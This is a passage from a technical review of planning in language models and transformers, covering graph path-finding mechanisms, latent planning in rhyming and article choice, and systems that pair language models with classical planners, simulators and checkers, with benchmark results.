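
In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on paths through a graph, written as sequences such as "1 3 1 2 3", which gives the starting node (1), the target (3) and the path (1, 2, 3). The network never receives the graph itself. In the test, it receives a start and a target that did not appear as a pair in training, and must write a path between them one node at a time.

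A safe next node has to meet two conditions: an arrow leads to it from the current node, and it leads on to the target. Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with a single layer can store the answers to both questions as tables of numbers in its weights. In their simplified version, the entry M[i, k] is high if an arrow leads from node i to node k, and V[t, k] is high if node k leads to target t. When the network is at node i, it chooses node k with probability

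P(k) = exp(M[i, k] + V[t, k]) / Σ exp(M[i, l] + V[t, l])

where the sum runs over every node l. A node is a clear favourite only if both of its entries are high.

Training on the example paths gives M high entries for the arrows that appear in some path. For each target, it gives V high entries for the nodes that appear after the starting node in some path to that target. The starting node does not count because the prompt supplies it, so the network never has to choose it as a next step.

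Suppose a map has five nodes and the arrows 1→2, 2→3, 2→4 and 4→5. The only training paths are 1→2→3 and 2→4→5, which together contain all four arrows. The table below shows each candidate's scores on two new problems, with 1 for a high entry and 0 for a low one.

| Candidate | From 2 to 3: arrow from 2 | Known to lead to 3 | Total | From 1 to 5: arrow from 1 | Known to lead to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
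| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the way from node 2 to node 3, the network picks node 3 because it is the only candidate with two points. This choice combines information about the current node with information about the goal.

On the way from 1 to 5, three candidates for the next node tie, and the network may choose node 4 or 5 although no arrow from node 1 leads there. The correct path, 1→2→4→5, begins in one training path and continues in the other. A person who saw both would join them at node 2, but training does not teach the network to do this, because its loss (the error that training reduces) is lowest when its choices match the frequencies in the training paths, and no training path to 5 includes a step onto node 2.

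Wang and colleagues found both the tables and the weakness in networks they had trained. On a map of 100 nodes, the high entries in the first table closely matched the real arrows. In the second table, nodes that led to the target only through a join had entries almost as low as those of nodes that did not lead there at all. In most cases, networks did much worse on problems that required joining paths, even with six layers instead of one.

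They also tried the 73 arrangements of four blocks. The networks reached nearly 100% on new pairs of arrangements, but none of the test pairs required joining training paths, so this experiment did not test for the weakness.

The result also does not show that the networks had an action model in the STRIPS sense, because they learned which arrangement follows which rather than a rule for unstacking any two blocks. Ten blocks have 59 million arrangements, for which each table would need about 3.5 quadrillion entries. The networks also looked up one step at a time rather than searching, much as a policy that covers many goals does.

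Emami and colleagues found that probes could still distinguish possible from impossible actions in networks that had stopped reaching their goals. The two tables may help explain this result, since a network can encode which actions are possible without encoding which of them lead to the goal.

### Learning from its own attempts

A network that practises and receives rewards can do better than one that only copies example paths. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on a map of 100 nodes and on Blocksworld. The copying network learned how often each node came next, given the target and the current node, so it sometimes gave little weight to arrows that were rare in its training data.

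In *policy gradient* training, the basis of the methods developers most often use on language models, the network writes its own paths and learns from the rewards they receive. If a correct path receives 1 and a wrong one receives 0, this is the same as training on the correct paths alone. The benefit comes from exploration, because the network can find correct paths that were missing from the original examples. But its answers also become less varied, and in the experiments it ended up writing a single path for each pair of nodes. Further training then made it worse on new pairs. A penalty for departing from the original network preserved variety but limited accuracy.

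*Q-learning* can join the paths that copying leaves separate. The network learns a value for each step, equal to the step's reward plus the highest value of any possible next step. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 1 for a move that doesn't follow an arrow.

On the five-node map with 5 as the target, the step from 4 to 5 has a value of 1. The steps from 2 to 4 and from 1 to 2 have no reward of their own, but each takes the value of the step after it, so both are also worth 1. A jump from 1 straight to 4 or 5 is penalized and is worth 0. At node 1 the network therefore picks node 2, a choice it could not make from the example paths.

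In general, the value of a step approaches A + R − 1, where A is 1 if the arrow exists and R is 1 if the next node leads to the target, whether or not any example showed it. The proof assumes that training keeps trying every combination of target, current node and next node, which is feasible with 100 nodes but not with 59 million.

Accuracy fell to nearly zero when training had no penalty for impossible steps and rewarded only finished paths that were valid throughout. Without the penalty, a jump from 1 to 4 gets the same value as a legitimate step to 4, so the values no longer reflect the map. Training the network this way therefore requires information about which steps are impossible, which is part of an action model.

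Wang and colleagues relate these results to the success of reasoning models such as o1, which were also trained with rewards. The comparison is loose, because the networks they studied had one layer and output the path without first generating any reasoning.

### Tracing back from the goal

ALPINE's networks had a single map stored in their weights. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) instead put a new map in each prompt, so the network had to work out the route from the prompt. Each map was a tree of 16 nodes, with at most two branches from each node. The prompt listed the tree's arrows in random order, then the goal, which was a node at the end of a branch, and then the root. The network had six layers and 1.2 million weights, and it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

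It did this mostly by working backward from the goal. Suppose that the path is 1→5→3→9, and the network has to choose the first step from node 1:

1. In the first layer, the network attaches to the end of each arrow the name of the node where the arrow starts. It also copies the goal, 9, to the position where it is about to write.
2. In the second layer, it looks for the arrow that ends at 9 and copies that arrow's start, 3, to the same position.
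3. In the third layer, it looks for the arrow that ends at 3 and copies 5.
4. In the fourth layer, it finds that the arrow to 5 starts at 1, where it is now. The next node is therefore 5.

Each layer moves up one level of the tree, so six layers can trace back at most five arrows. For longer paths, the network also traces back from several other nodes at the same time, using positions in the prompt as working memory, and joins the resulting path segments. If that is not enough, it uses a rough rule that checks whether a branch from the current node ends immediately.

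The main evidence for this mechanism comes from swapping parts of the network's computation between trees. If the fourth layer only supplies the node three levels above the goal, its contribution should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that position. Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps and found that the network kept nearly all of its performance for paths of up to five arrows. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it tests what information the network uses as well as what information it contains.

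The network's method resembles backward search, but exactly one arrow leads into each node of the trees, so there is only one way back from the goal. Backward search is harder in Blocksworld, where several actions can produce a wanted property and a planner has to choose among them.

### A shortcut that replaces the plan

A network can also fail to learn this backward trace, even on a simpler map. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) used star-shaped maps, with several arms leading out from a start node. Suppose the arms are 1→6→3→8 and 1→4→9→2, and the goal is node 2. The prompt lists the arrows in random order, and the answer is 1, 4, 9, 2. Only the first step requires a choice, because after that each arm has just one way forward. Working backward from the goal requires no choice, because the only way back from 2 is through 9 and 4.

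The trouble comes from *teacher forcing*, the usual way to train language models, in which the network predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, whatever it would have written itself. To predict 9, it can look up the arrow that starts at the preceding 4, and it can find the 2 after 9 in the same way. The network learns this shortcut quickly, and then only one token in each answer can teach it anything about the goal.

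That token is hard to learn on its own. To get the 4 right, the network has to learn to trace the whole path back from the goal, and training doesn't reward it for learning only part of the trace. In the test, it guesses an arm and follows it to the end, which is often the wrong one. Both transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, failed this way. Bachmann and Nagarajan called the shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

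This failure differs from the build-up of small errors over a long plan. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has learned the task, and a checker that catches its mistakes may be enough to fix the plan. A network that relies on the shortcut never learned to choose the first step. If the star has only two arms, a checker that allows retries will soon find the path anyway, but only by trial and error.

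Bachmann and Nagarajan had some success with training that hides the correct earlier tokens and makes the network predict several tokens at once. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this remedy did not work consistently, but treats its partial success as further evidence against teacher forcing. It was then still an open question whether an ordinary language model could learn the star task under teacher forcing at all. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reports changes to the training that make this possible.

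Brinkmann's network also learned by predicting the next node, yet it learned to trace back from the goal, probably because trees include easier cases. Many nodes along a path in a tree have two branches, so the network has to choose repeatedly, and some of those choices are only a step or two from the goal. It can learn to trace back one arrow first and extend the trace later. In a star whose arms all have the same length, the only choice is at the center, a full arm's length from the goal.

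Writing out the steps also lets a network trace a path with fewer layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to write the path from the goal back to the root of a tree. It can also learn to write the path from the root to the goal in two stages, with some attention heads (the parts that pass information between tokens) following the path and others keeping track of the stage. Both skills carry over to new trees. Brinkmann's network needed a layer for each arrow because it had to finish the trace before writing anything, whereas a network that writes down each node can reuse the same layer to find the next.

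### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

No one has found a map this neatly laid out in a large language model. Researchers have instead asked whether such a model selects a later word in advance and whether that choice affects the words before it. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the end of the second line has to rhyme with the end of the first. A model could *improvise*, writing the second line word by word and selecting a rhyme only at the end, or it could select the rhyme early and write the line to lead up to it.

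In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into *features*, patterns that each tend to represent one concept. They found a feature for "rabbit" that was active before the model wrote the second line.

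A feature like this might reflect a likely rhyme without influencing the line. To test this, the researchers intervened on the features directly to change the model's planned word. The line then ended in a different word, and the words leading up to it changed to suit the new ending. An improvising model might also have ended on a different rhyme, but there would have been no reason for the earlier words to change to suit it.

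Other models do not necessarily work this way. In 2025, Jatin Nainani and colleagues proposed causal tests to distinguish planning from improvisation and applied them to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Gemma improvised on the same kind of rhyming task. When it wrote code, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even on similar problems.

### Latent planning and model size

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the rhyme experiment into a definition. A model engages in *latent planning* if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

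- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, beyond the very next token.
- *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to write a context that the word or concept fits.

The first condition alone is too easy to meet. A model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" and then write "is Austin". But it would have written "is" for any capital, so its representation of "Austin" did not affect the word before it. Being able to decode a future word from the activations is an even weaker condition. If a model only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, even though such counting requires no plan.

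Hanna and Ameisen tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" if it is going to say "accountant". Only the largest model whose features they examined did this reliably.

| Size of Qwen-3 model | Choice of article | Features for the planned word when "an" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | always "a" | seldom active |
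| 4B and 8B | "an" some of the time, more often in the larger model | far fewer active in failures than in successes |
| 14B | "an" in more than 80% of the cases that need it | many active in both |

To test whether the features mattered, they switched off the features for words like "accountant" in cases where a model had been right, and it chose "an" less often. When they made the features five times stronger in cases where a model had been wrong, it chose "an" much more often. This also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so those models seem to have the same mechanism in a weaker form. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the common choice and needs no preparation.

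The model might treat "an accountant" as one long expression, so Hanna and Ameisen use a similar test in which it has to write "there is 1 dog" or "there are 2 dogs" after a small subtraction. The words "is 1" are less plausible as a stock phrase. The smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they did not choose the verb to fit the number that came next.

Couplets gave much weaker results. The 14B model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the features for one rhyme sound at the end of the first line with those for another, the model switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which shows forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the original second lines and from those written with the replaced features, then had the model complete both sets while steering it towards the new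 rhyme. It found the new rhyme about equally often in both, which suggests that the altered lines did not lead up to it any better than the originals.

The circuits they traced fit this result. The larger Qwen models start the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, they retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line and use it to select a matching word. In a small minority of couplets, the 14B model had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night". Strengthening features like these in simple stories sometimes led the larger models to write a whole fitting phrase.

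Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may be part of why models plan so little. During training, a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict the next word. A model that learns from its own output has to continue from its mistakes, so its training may encourage planning more.

### Information that a model has but does not use

Couplets also show that probes can be misleading. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. It focused on the line break, the last token before the second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from the activations at the line break than from those at the next token.

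Ma and Rui then checked whether the models used this information. They ran a model on two first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and let the model write the second line. In one case it wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear" even though that word was not in the "fright" run's first line. The table shows how often the copied activations changed the rhyme in this way.

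| Model | Copied at the last word of line one | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on rhyme information at the line break. About halfway through its 62 layers, the rhyme information that affects the output moves from the last word of the first line to the line break, nearly all of it through five attention heads. Every other model used the information at the last word, although the larger ones also had readable rhyme information at the line break. Size alone does not explain the difference, because Llama-3 70B is much larger than Gemma-3 27B. The experiment used only five pairs of first lines, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between Gemma-3 27B and the other models is very wide.

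A model that relies on the last word of the first line may be looking up the rhyme only when it needs it, but it could also be planning, by using that word at the start of the second line to choose a rhyme. Gemma's use of the line break is not enough to show latent planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, because Ma and Rui tested only whether the line ended in the new rhyme, not whether the earlier words had prepared for it.

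### Future words and the effects of actions

A planner in Blocksworld has to predict how each action changes the world, because picking up a block changes which actions are possible next. Choosing a future word is different, because the words a poet writes to lead up to "rabbit" change only the text. The nearest parallel in the language experiments is "an", which has to come before "accountant" much as a precondition has to hold before an action. But a model can learn that pairing as a pattern in English, without predicting any change of state.

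The experiments with rhymes and articles therefore concern the goal half of the account. They are good evidence that some language models can represent something they will write later, usually only a few words ahead, and that this representation can influence the words before it. They don't, however, provide evidence that the models have an action model. The path-finding experiments address how a network combines a goal with knowledge of what each step leads to, but those networks are tiny and are given ready-made arrows instead of preconditions and effects.

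These experiments also all concern what a network computes before it writes its next token. Finding little latent planning when a model writes couplets therefore isn't evidence that it can't plan with reasoning tokens.

A direct test would be to give a large model a Blocksworld problem, find its internal representation of a property such as "the hand is empty", change that representation, and see whether the model's next action changes as the preconditions require. None of the studies of couplets or paths included this test on a large model. Emami and colleagues came closest, with their probes of Blocksworld planners.

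## Supplying the missing parts with prompts, planners and checkers

A language model that plans badly on its own may still be useful in a larger system. Planning from action effects involves four jobs: supplying the action model, stating the goal, searching for a sequence of actions, and checking the result. Engineers have divided these jobs among people, language models and ordinary programs in several ways.

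| Arrangement | Action model | Goal | Search | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | person | person | language model | language model |
| Translation into PDDL | person | language model | classical planner | classical planner |
| Generated action model | language model | language model | classical planner or language model | person or simulator |
| Generated search code | person or language model | person or language model | program, partly written by the language model | program |
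| Propose and check | person, inside the checker | person | language model | program |
| Planning over software tools | program | language model | classical planner | program and language model |

If two systems differ in only one of these jobs, the difference in their scores shows how much that job matters.

### A prompt based on means-ends analysis

A prompt can give a language model a procedure to follow while leaving it to do the search. *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (Li and Kingsford, 2026) describes a prompt called MEDAKA, based on the method of the General Problem Solver. Li and Kingsford tested it on LiquidWorld, a set of 189 problems about mixing liquids. The only action is to pour some volume from one vessel into another, and a mixture keeps its proportions when poured. A planner has to calculate the right volume because it can be any number,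 which makes it impossible to list the possible actions and try them one by one.

With MEDAKA, the model repeats these steps:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and list every difference. If there are none, stop.
2. Choose a difference and propose an action that would reduce it, such as "pour into V4", even if the source and the amount are still unknown.
3. Check whether the action is ready, which means that its preconditions hold and all its quantities are known. If something is missing, make that a subgoal, work it out by algebra and check again.
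4. Take the action and write out the full new state, including the vessels that the action did not touch.

GPS also turned unmet preconditions into goals. MEDAKA treats an unknown quantity in the same way.

In one problem, vessels V1, V2 and V3 hold 10 litres of liquids L1, L2 and L3 respectively, and V4 is empty. The goal is 5 litres in V4 with 40% L1, 40% L2 and 20% L3, so V4 needs 2 litres of L1, 2 of L2 and 1 of L3. Suppose the model starts with L1 and proposes pouring into V4. This action isn't ready because the source is unknown, but only V1 contains L1, so it becomes "pour from V1 into V4". The amount is still unknown, but V1 holds 10 litres of pure L1, so it can supply the 2 litres needed. Repeating the procedure for the other two liquids completes the plan.

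| Action | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | Still missing from V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 10 L | 10 L | 10 L | empty | 2 L of L1, 2 L of L2, 1 L of L3 |
| Pour 2 L from V1 into V4 | 8 L | 10 L | 10 L | 2 L, all L1 | 2 L of L2, 1 L of L3 |
| Pour 2 L from V2 into V4 | 8 L | 8 L | 10 L | 4 L, half L1 and half L2 | 1 L of L3 |
| Pour 1 L from V3 into V4 | 8 L | 8 L | 9 L | 5 L, 40% L1, 40% L2, 20% L3 | nothing |

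The calculation is harder when a source is already a mixture. In another problem, V1 holds L2, V2 holds a mixture of 40% L1 and 60% L3, and V3 holds L3. The goal is 2 litres with 13.43% L1, 30.52% L2 and 56.05% L3. Only V2 contains L1, and getting the required 0.27 litres takes 0.67 litres of the mixture. This also adds 0.40 litres of L3, so V3 has to supply only 0.72 of the 1.12 litres of L3 required. The remaining 0.61 litres come from V1.

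One model attempted this problem with AoT+, a rival prompt whose worked example tries actions and backtracks when they fail. It guessed 1 litre from V2 and half a litre from each of the others, which gave the right volume in the wrong proportions. It then added small corrections and poured some of the mixture back into V1 to remove the excess. Pouring the mixture back can't separate the liquids, and it contaminates V1.

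Li and Kingsford compared MEDAKA with AoT+ and with an ordinary request to reason step by step. In 136 of the problems, liquids can be poured straight from the sources into the target vessels. In the other 53, they must pass through intermediate vessels, called pools, and the plan must also determine what goes into each pool. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| Model | Direct: step by step | Direct: AoT+ | Direct: MEDAKA | Pools: step by step | Pools: AoT+ | Pools: MEDAKA |
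|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95 | 97 | 97 | 33 | 55 | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85 | 91 | 94 | 16 | 21 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 90 | 91 | 29 | 49 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 24 | 45 | 9 | 10 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 | 20 | 51 | 15 | 11 | 15 |

All three prompts stated the same rules for pouring, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an action model even when it failed on the pool problems. It needed a better way of using those rules. GPT-5.4 gained as much from AoT+ as from MEDAKA. The two older models and two small Gemma 4 models from Google improved mainly on the direct problems.

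MEDAKA used about two to four times as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning. To allow for this, Li and Kingsford gave step-by-step reasoning three attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. MEDAKA still did better with a single attempt on four of the seven models. But Li and Kingsford had the models pick the most probable token each time, which tends to make repeated attempts similar, so the three attempts were a weak way to use the extra tokens.

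They also removed each half of the prompt in turn.

| Version of the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6, all problems | Gemini 3 Flash, all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 77.8% | 65.6% |
| MEDAKA without the instructions on subgoals | 91.0% | 75.1% |
| MEDAKA without the instructions on state tracking and calculation | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Full MEDAKA | 94.5% | 82.0% |

Either half alone gives more than half of the improvement. Means-ends analysis therefore explains only part of the gain, and some of it may come from anything that makes a model calculate before it acts. The researchers switched off the models' built-in long reasoning in all these tests, so the results don't show whether MEDAKA would help a model that already reasons at length.

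### Planning backward by turning the problem round

*Thinking Forward and Backward* (Ren, Ichter and Majumdar, 2024) tested a simpler way of starting from the goal, by asking GPT-4o to write the steps of a plan from last to first. This should help when few routes lead to the goal, as when a robot has to reach a bedroom at the end of a long hallway. GPT-4o tended to plan better in the direction where a simple search would examine fewer states, but overall it was worse at planning backward. In Blocksworld with four blocks, it succeeded 39.5% of the time forward and 20.5% backward.

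The researchers then had GPT-4o swap the initial state with the goal and plan forward in the new problem. To turn the result into a plan for the original problem, GPT-4o reversed the order of the actions and replaced each with its opposite, so that "put yellow on red" became "unstack yellow from red". The next table shows results for finding the shortest path on maps of 12 nodes with one-way arrows. GPT-4o had up to six attempts with each method and chose its final answer from them.

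| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Forward | 62.5% |
| Backward | 29.0% |
| Forward on the swapped problem | 67.0% |
| A random mixture of the original and swapped problems | 80.0% |

GPT-4o could evidently plan from the goal but had trouble writing the steps in reverse order. The mixture did best because it produced more varied candidates.

Swapping works only if every action has an opposite, which rules out actions such as cooking an egg. It also needs a complete description of the goal state, whereas planning problems usually specify only part of it. Classical backward search has neither limitation.

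### Generated PDDL

If a language model is better at understanding a request than at searching, an engineer can give the search to a classical planner. In LLM+P, which Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, a person writes the PDDL domain once. For each task, the language model translates an English description of the initial state and the goal into a PDDL problem, and the planner solves it. The plan is valid if the domain and the translation are correct.

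Someone still has to describe the initial state, which is awkward for a household robot that works for months. *L3M+P* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds a stored record of the state, which a language model updates from reports. Given a report that Gary went to Alexander's bedroom and put the red pen on the table, the model should remove the facts that Gary is in Jessica's bedroom and that the pen is in his hand, and add the new locations, in effect producing a delete list and an add list for a single event.

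They tested the system in a simulated house with GPT-4o and the same planner throughout.

| How the system kept its record of the state | Updates correct | Plans that worked |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | – | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o read the whole record before each update | 71.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o read only the relevant part, and a program rejected badly formed updates | 98% | 90% |

When the planner and the PDDL domain were held constant, better state tracking produced better plans. A planner can't make up for a wrong initial state, because it plans from whatever state it is given.

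Lin Guan and colleagues, also in 2023, had the language model write the action model itself. It drafted each action's preconditions and effects in turn, adding new properties to a shared list as needed, then corrected the drafts with help from a validator and human experts. *Planning in the LLM Era* (2026) reviews this and later work, including a method that replaces the human corrections by generating many versions of each action and filtering them automatically. Katz, Kokel and colleagues note in the review that most such systems check the syntax of the PDDL but seldom detect deeper errors, such as a missing precondition.

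If the action model gives an action an unnecessary precondition or leaves out an add effect, the planner may find no plan for a task that is possible. If the model leaves out a precondition or a delete effect, the planner may return a plan that fails in the real world.

Suppose a language model writes the Blocksworld action unstack(x, y) correctly, except that it omits clear(x) and hand-empty from the delete list. The shortest plan for the three-block problem is then the same five-action plan that delete relaxation gives, in which the hand picks up B without first putting C down. A real hand will fail at the second action. A good planner does not protect against this error, because a planner that looks for a shortest plan will always return the faulty one.

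*LODGE* (Kienle, Alt and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator to find such errors. The language model first writes a few high-level actions and a plan, then breaks each action down until it matches a skill the robot already has. The simulator carries out each skill, and a program compares the properties that actually changed with those the action model predicted. If they differ, the language model decides whether the fault lies in the action model, the plan or the choice of skill, and tries again up to 20 times. In the Blocksworld example, the simulator would show that the hand is not empty after the first action. The program can compare only properties that someone has taught the system to recognise, so it doesn't check any that the language model invents.

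Kienle and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, on delivery and household tasks that took 23 skills on average.

| Method | Logistics (21 tasks) | Household (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini alone | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with errors reported by the simulator | 17 | 13 |
| Guan and colleagues' method without human corrections, plus a classical planner | 0 | 0 |
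| LODGE | 20 | 13 |

The action models in the third row were all unsolvable. Many had separate properties for the same fact, such as appliance-on and appliance-off, and their actions often changed one without the other. For example, an action might turn an appliance on without making appliance-off false, so any later action that required appliance-off to be false could never be taken. Guan and colleagues' full method depends on people to correct this kind of mistake, so the zeros are not a fair measure of it.

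The simulator's reports account for most of the improvement over GPT-4.1 mini alone. Writing an explicit action model added three tasks in Logistics and none in Household, but the system can reuse the action model, which reduced the tokens that later tasks needed.

The classical planner did not always improve LODGE's results. GPT-4.1 mini solved 20 of the 21 Logistics tasks when it wrote the plans itself, but only 15 when it also saw the classical planner's plans. Kienle and colleagues think the planner was exploiting flaws in the generated action models. For GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, seeing the planner's plans raised the score from one to seven when the prompt also described the domain. Chance may explain part of these differences, since each version was run only once on 21 tasks.

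### Generated search code

Katz and colleagues recommend using a language model to build a planner and then running the planner without it. Methods such as Tree of Thoughts call a language model for each state they examine, which is so slow that they can explore only a tiny part of the problem. In their 2024 method, *Thought of Search*, the language model instead writes two short programs. One returns every state that a single action can reach from a given state, so it is an action model written as code. The other checks whether a state satisfies the goal. An ordinary search program then runs both as often as necessary. A later version, AutoToS, tests the code automatically and has the language model correct it, but people still had to decide how to represent a state.

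This search is blind unless it has a heuristic, and a language model can write that too. In 2025, before they compared language models with planners, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp supplied the PDDL and had a language model write a Python heuristic for each domain. Chen, Zenn and colleagues extended the idea to policies in a planner called LMPlan, in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025).

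For each domain, Chen and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini Flash models the PDDL domain, two sample problems, and an example program for a different domain. Each model wrote ten heuristics and ten policies. The researchers ran these on ten small problems and kept the heuristic and the policy that performed best. After that, LMPlan did not call a language model.

A generated policy is meant to take the current state and return an action whose preconditions hold. If it returns an action that isn't possible, LMPlan picks a possible one at random. LMPlan updates the state with the real action model and stops when the goal holds, so every plan it returns is valid. However, the policy may never reach the goal.

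The next table shows how many of 90 problems each method solved, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. "Combined" means that LMPlan used the policy alone or a search guided by both the policy and the heuristic, whichever had done better on the small problems. Corrêa and colleagues did not test their heuristics on two of the domains.

| Domain | LAMA | Corrêa and colleagues' heuristics | LMPlan heuristics | LMPlan policies | LMPlan combined |
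|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 61 | 66 | 33 | 90 | 90 |
| Childsnack | 35 | 22 | 15 | 11 | 19 |
| Ferry | 68 | – | 59 | 90 | 90 |
| Floortile | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 | 63 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 67 | 32 | 32 | 12 | 35 |
| Satellite | 89 | – | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Sokoban | 40 | 30 | 32 | 0 | 34 |
| Spanner | 30 | 70 | 46 | 90 | 90 |
| Transport | 66 | 59 | 55 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 557 | 373 | 397 | 563 | 630 |

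Corrêa and colleagues' heuristics solved 373 problems on the eight shared domains, while LAMA solved 400 and a search with FF's heuristic solved 297. The generated heuristics were therefore generally more useful than FF's, though the results come from different computers.

LMPlan's policies either solved every problem in a domain or did badly. They succeeded in six domains, each of which has a simple routine that works for problems of any size, and solved nothing in Sokoban and Floortile. Language models show a similar pattern when they write plans directly, but the policies carried out routines more reliably. In the later contest, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed some of the Miconic and Transport problems when writing out whole plans. LMPlan's policies solved all of their problems in those domains, although older models wrote the policies. The two sets of problems were different, but the comparison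 suggests that the language model's difficulty in these domains lies in tracking the state and writing out hundreds of actions, which a short program does without error.

In several Transport problems, the policy's plans cost up to 100 times as much as LAMA's, partly because it made random moves that undid earlier ones. LMPlan's heuristics led to plans about as good as LAMA's.

### Proposing plans to a checker

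In LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, the language model does the search by writing plans, which outside programs called critics check. If a critic finds an error, such as an action whose precondition does not hold, the model receives a description of the error and writes another plan. This repeats until every critic accepts a plan or the attempts run out.

If the critics contain a correct action model, any plan that passes them is valid. But the critics only reject plans, so the system fails if the language model never proposes a good one. Such a failure also doesn't show whether the task is impossible or the language model just hasn't solved it yet.

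Kienle and colleagues' version of GPT-4.1 mini with simulator reports works this way. With up to 20 rounds of corrections, the language model could often repair a plan after the simulator reported what was wrong. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the error reports and the extra attempts. An experimenter could separate them by allowing 20 attempts and reporting only that each one had failed.

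Checking takes little computation when a program can do it, but each rejected plan requires another call to the language model. Katz and colleagues also object that the system solves each problem separately and keeps nothing for the next one.

### Planning over software tools

Two studies from 2026 compare a program's search with a language model's on tasks like those of software agents. In *GATS*, Williams and Nowicki (2026) report that a tree search with an exact action model solved all 100 artificial tasks. An agent that used Llama 3.2, a Meta model, to guide a tree search solved 92%, and one that used it to choose each action directly solved 64%. This is weak evidence, because the researchers wrote the tasks themselves and most needed only a few steps. Their program also rated each state by searching from there to the goal, which is nearly the same as solving the problem when problems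 are this small.

Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, offer a better comparison. Their system, CGAP, answers requests by calling software tools. Suppose a user wants the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. CGAP handles the request as follows:

1. A program turns each tool's description into an action. The inputs that the tool requires become preconditions, and its outputs become add effects. The forecast tool, for example, needs coordinates and a date.
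2. A language model reads the request and lists one goal for each result the user wants, in this case three forecasts.
3. A classical planner finds a shortest plan. It has five actions: look up a city, work out a date, and get three forecasts.
4. A language model carries out the plan and adds any calls that it lacks, here a lookup for Nice and a second date. A program checks that these additions don't invalidate the rest of the plan.
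5. After each forecast, a program and a language model check that the result matches the request.

The plan in the third step is too short because the state records only that some coordinates are available, not which city they belong to. The planner doesn't have the actual values until the tools return them. Every value passed to a tool must also be labeled with its source, either the user's words or an earlier result.

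Shrestha and colleagues then replaced only the planner. In one version, a language model wrote the plan from the same action model and could correct an invalid plan once. In another, a simpler program worked backward from the goals and ignored delete effects. The table shows scores with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, on four sets of tasks. The "settings" column covers the ToolSandbox tasks where one action can affect whether another is possible. For example, a phone needs cellular service to send a message.

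| System | ToolSandbox | ToolSandbox, settings | Travel requests | Multi-turn tool use | Shop orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent without CGAP | 52.3 | 62.8 | 47.6 | 34.0 | 47.4 |
| CGAP, language model writes the plan | 64.4 | 70.7 | 53.6 | 42.0 | 53.5 |
| CGAP, planner ignores delete effects | 78.1 | 89.5 | 57.6 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
| CGAP, full search | 81.2 | 98.4 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 61.4 |

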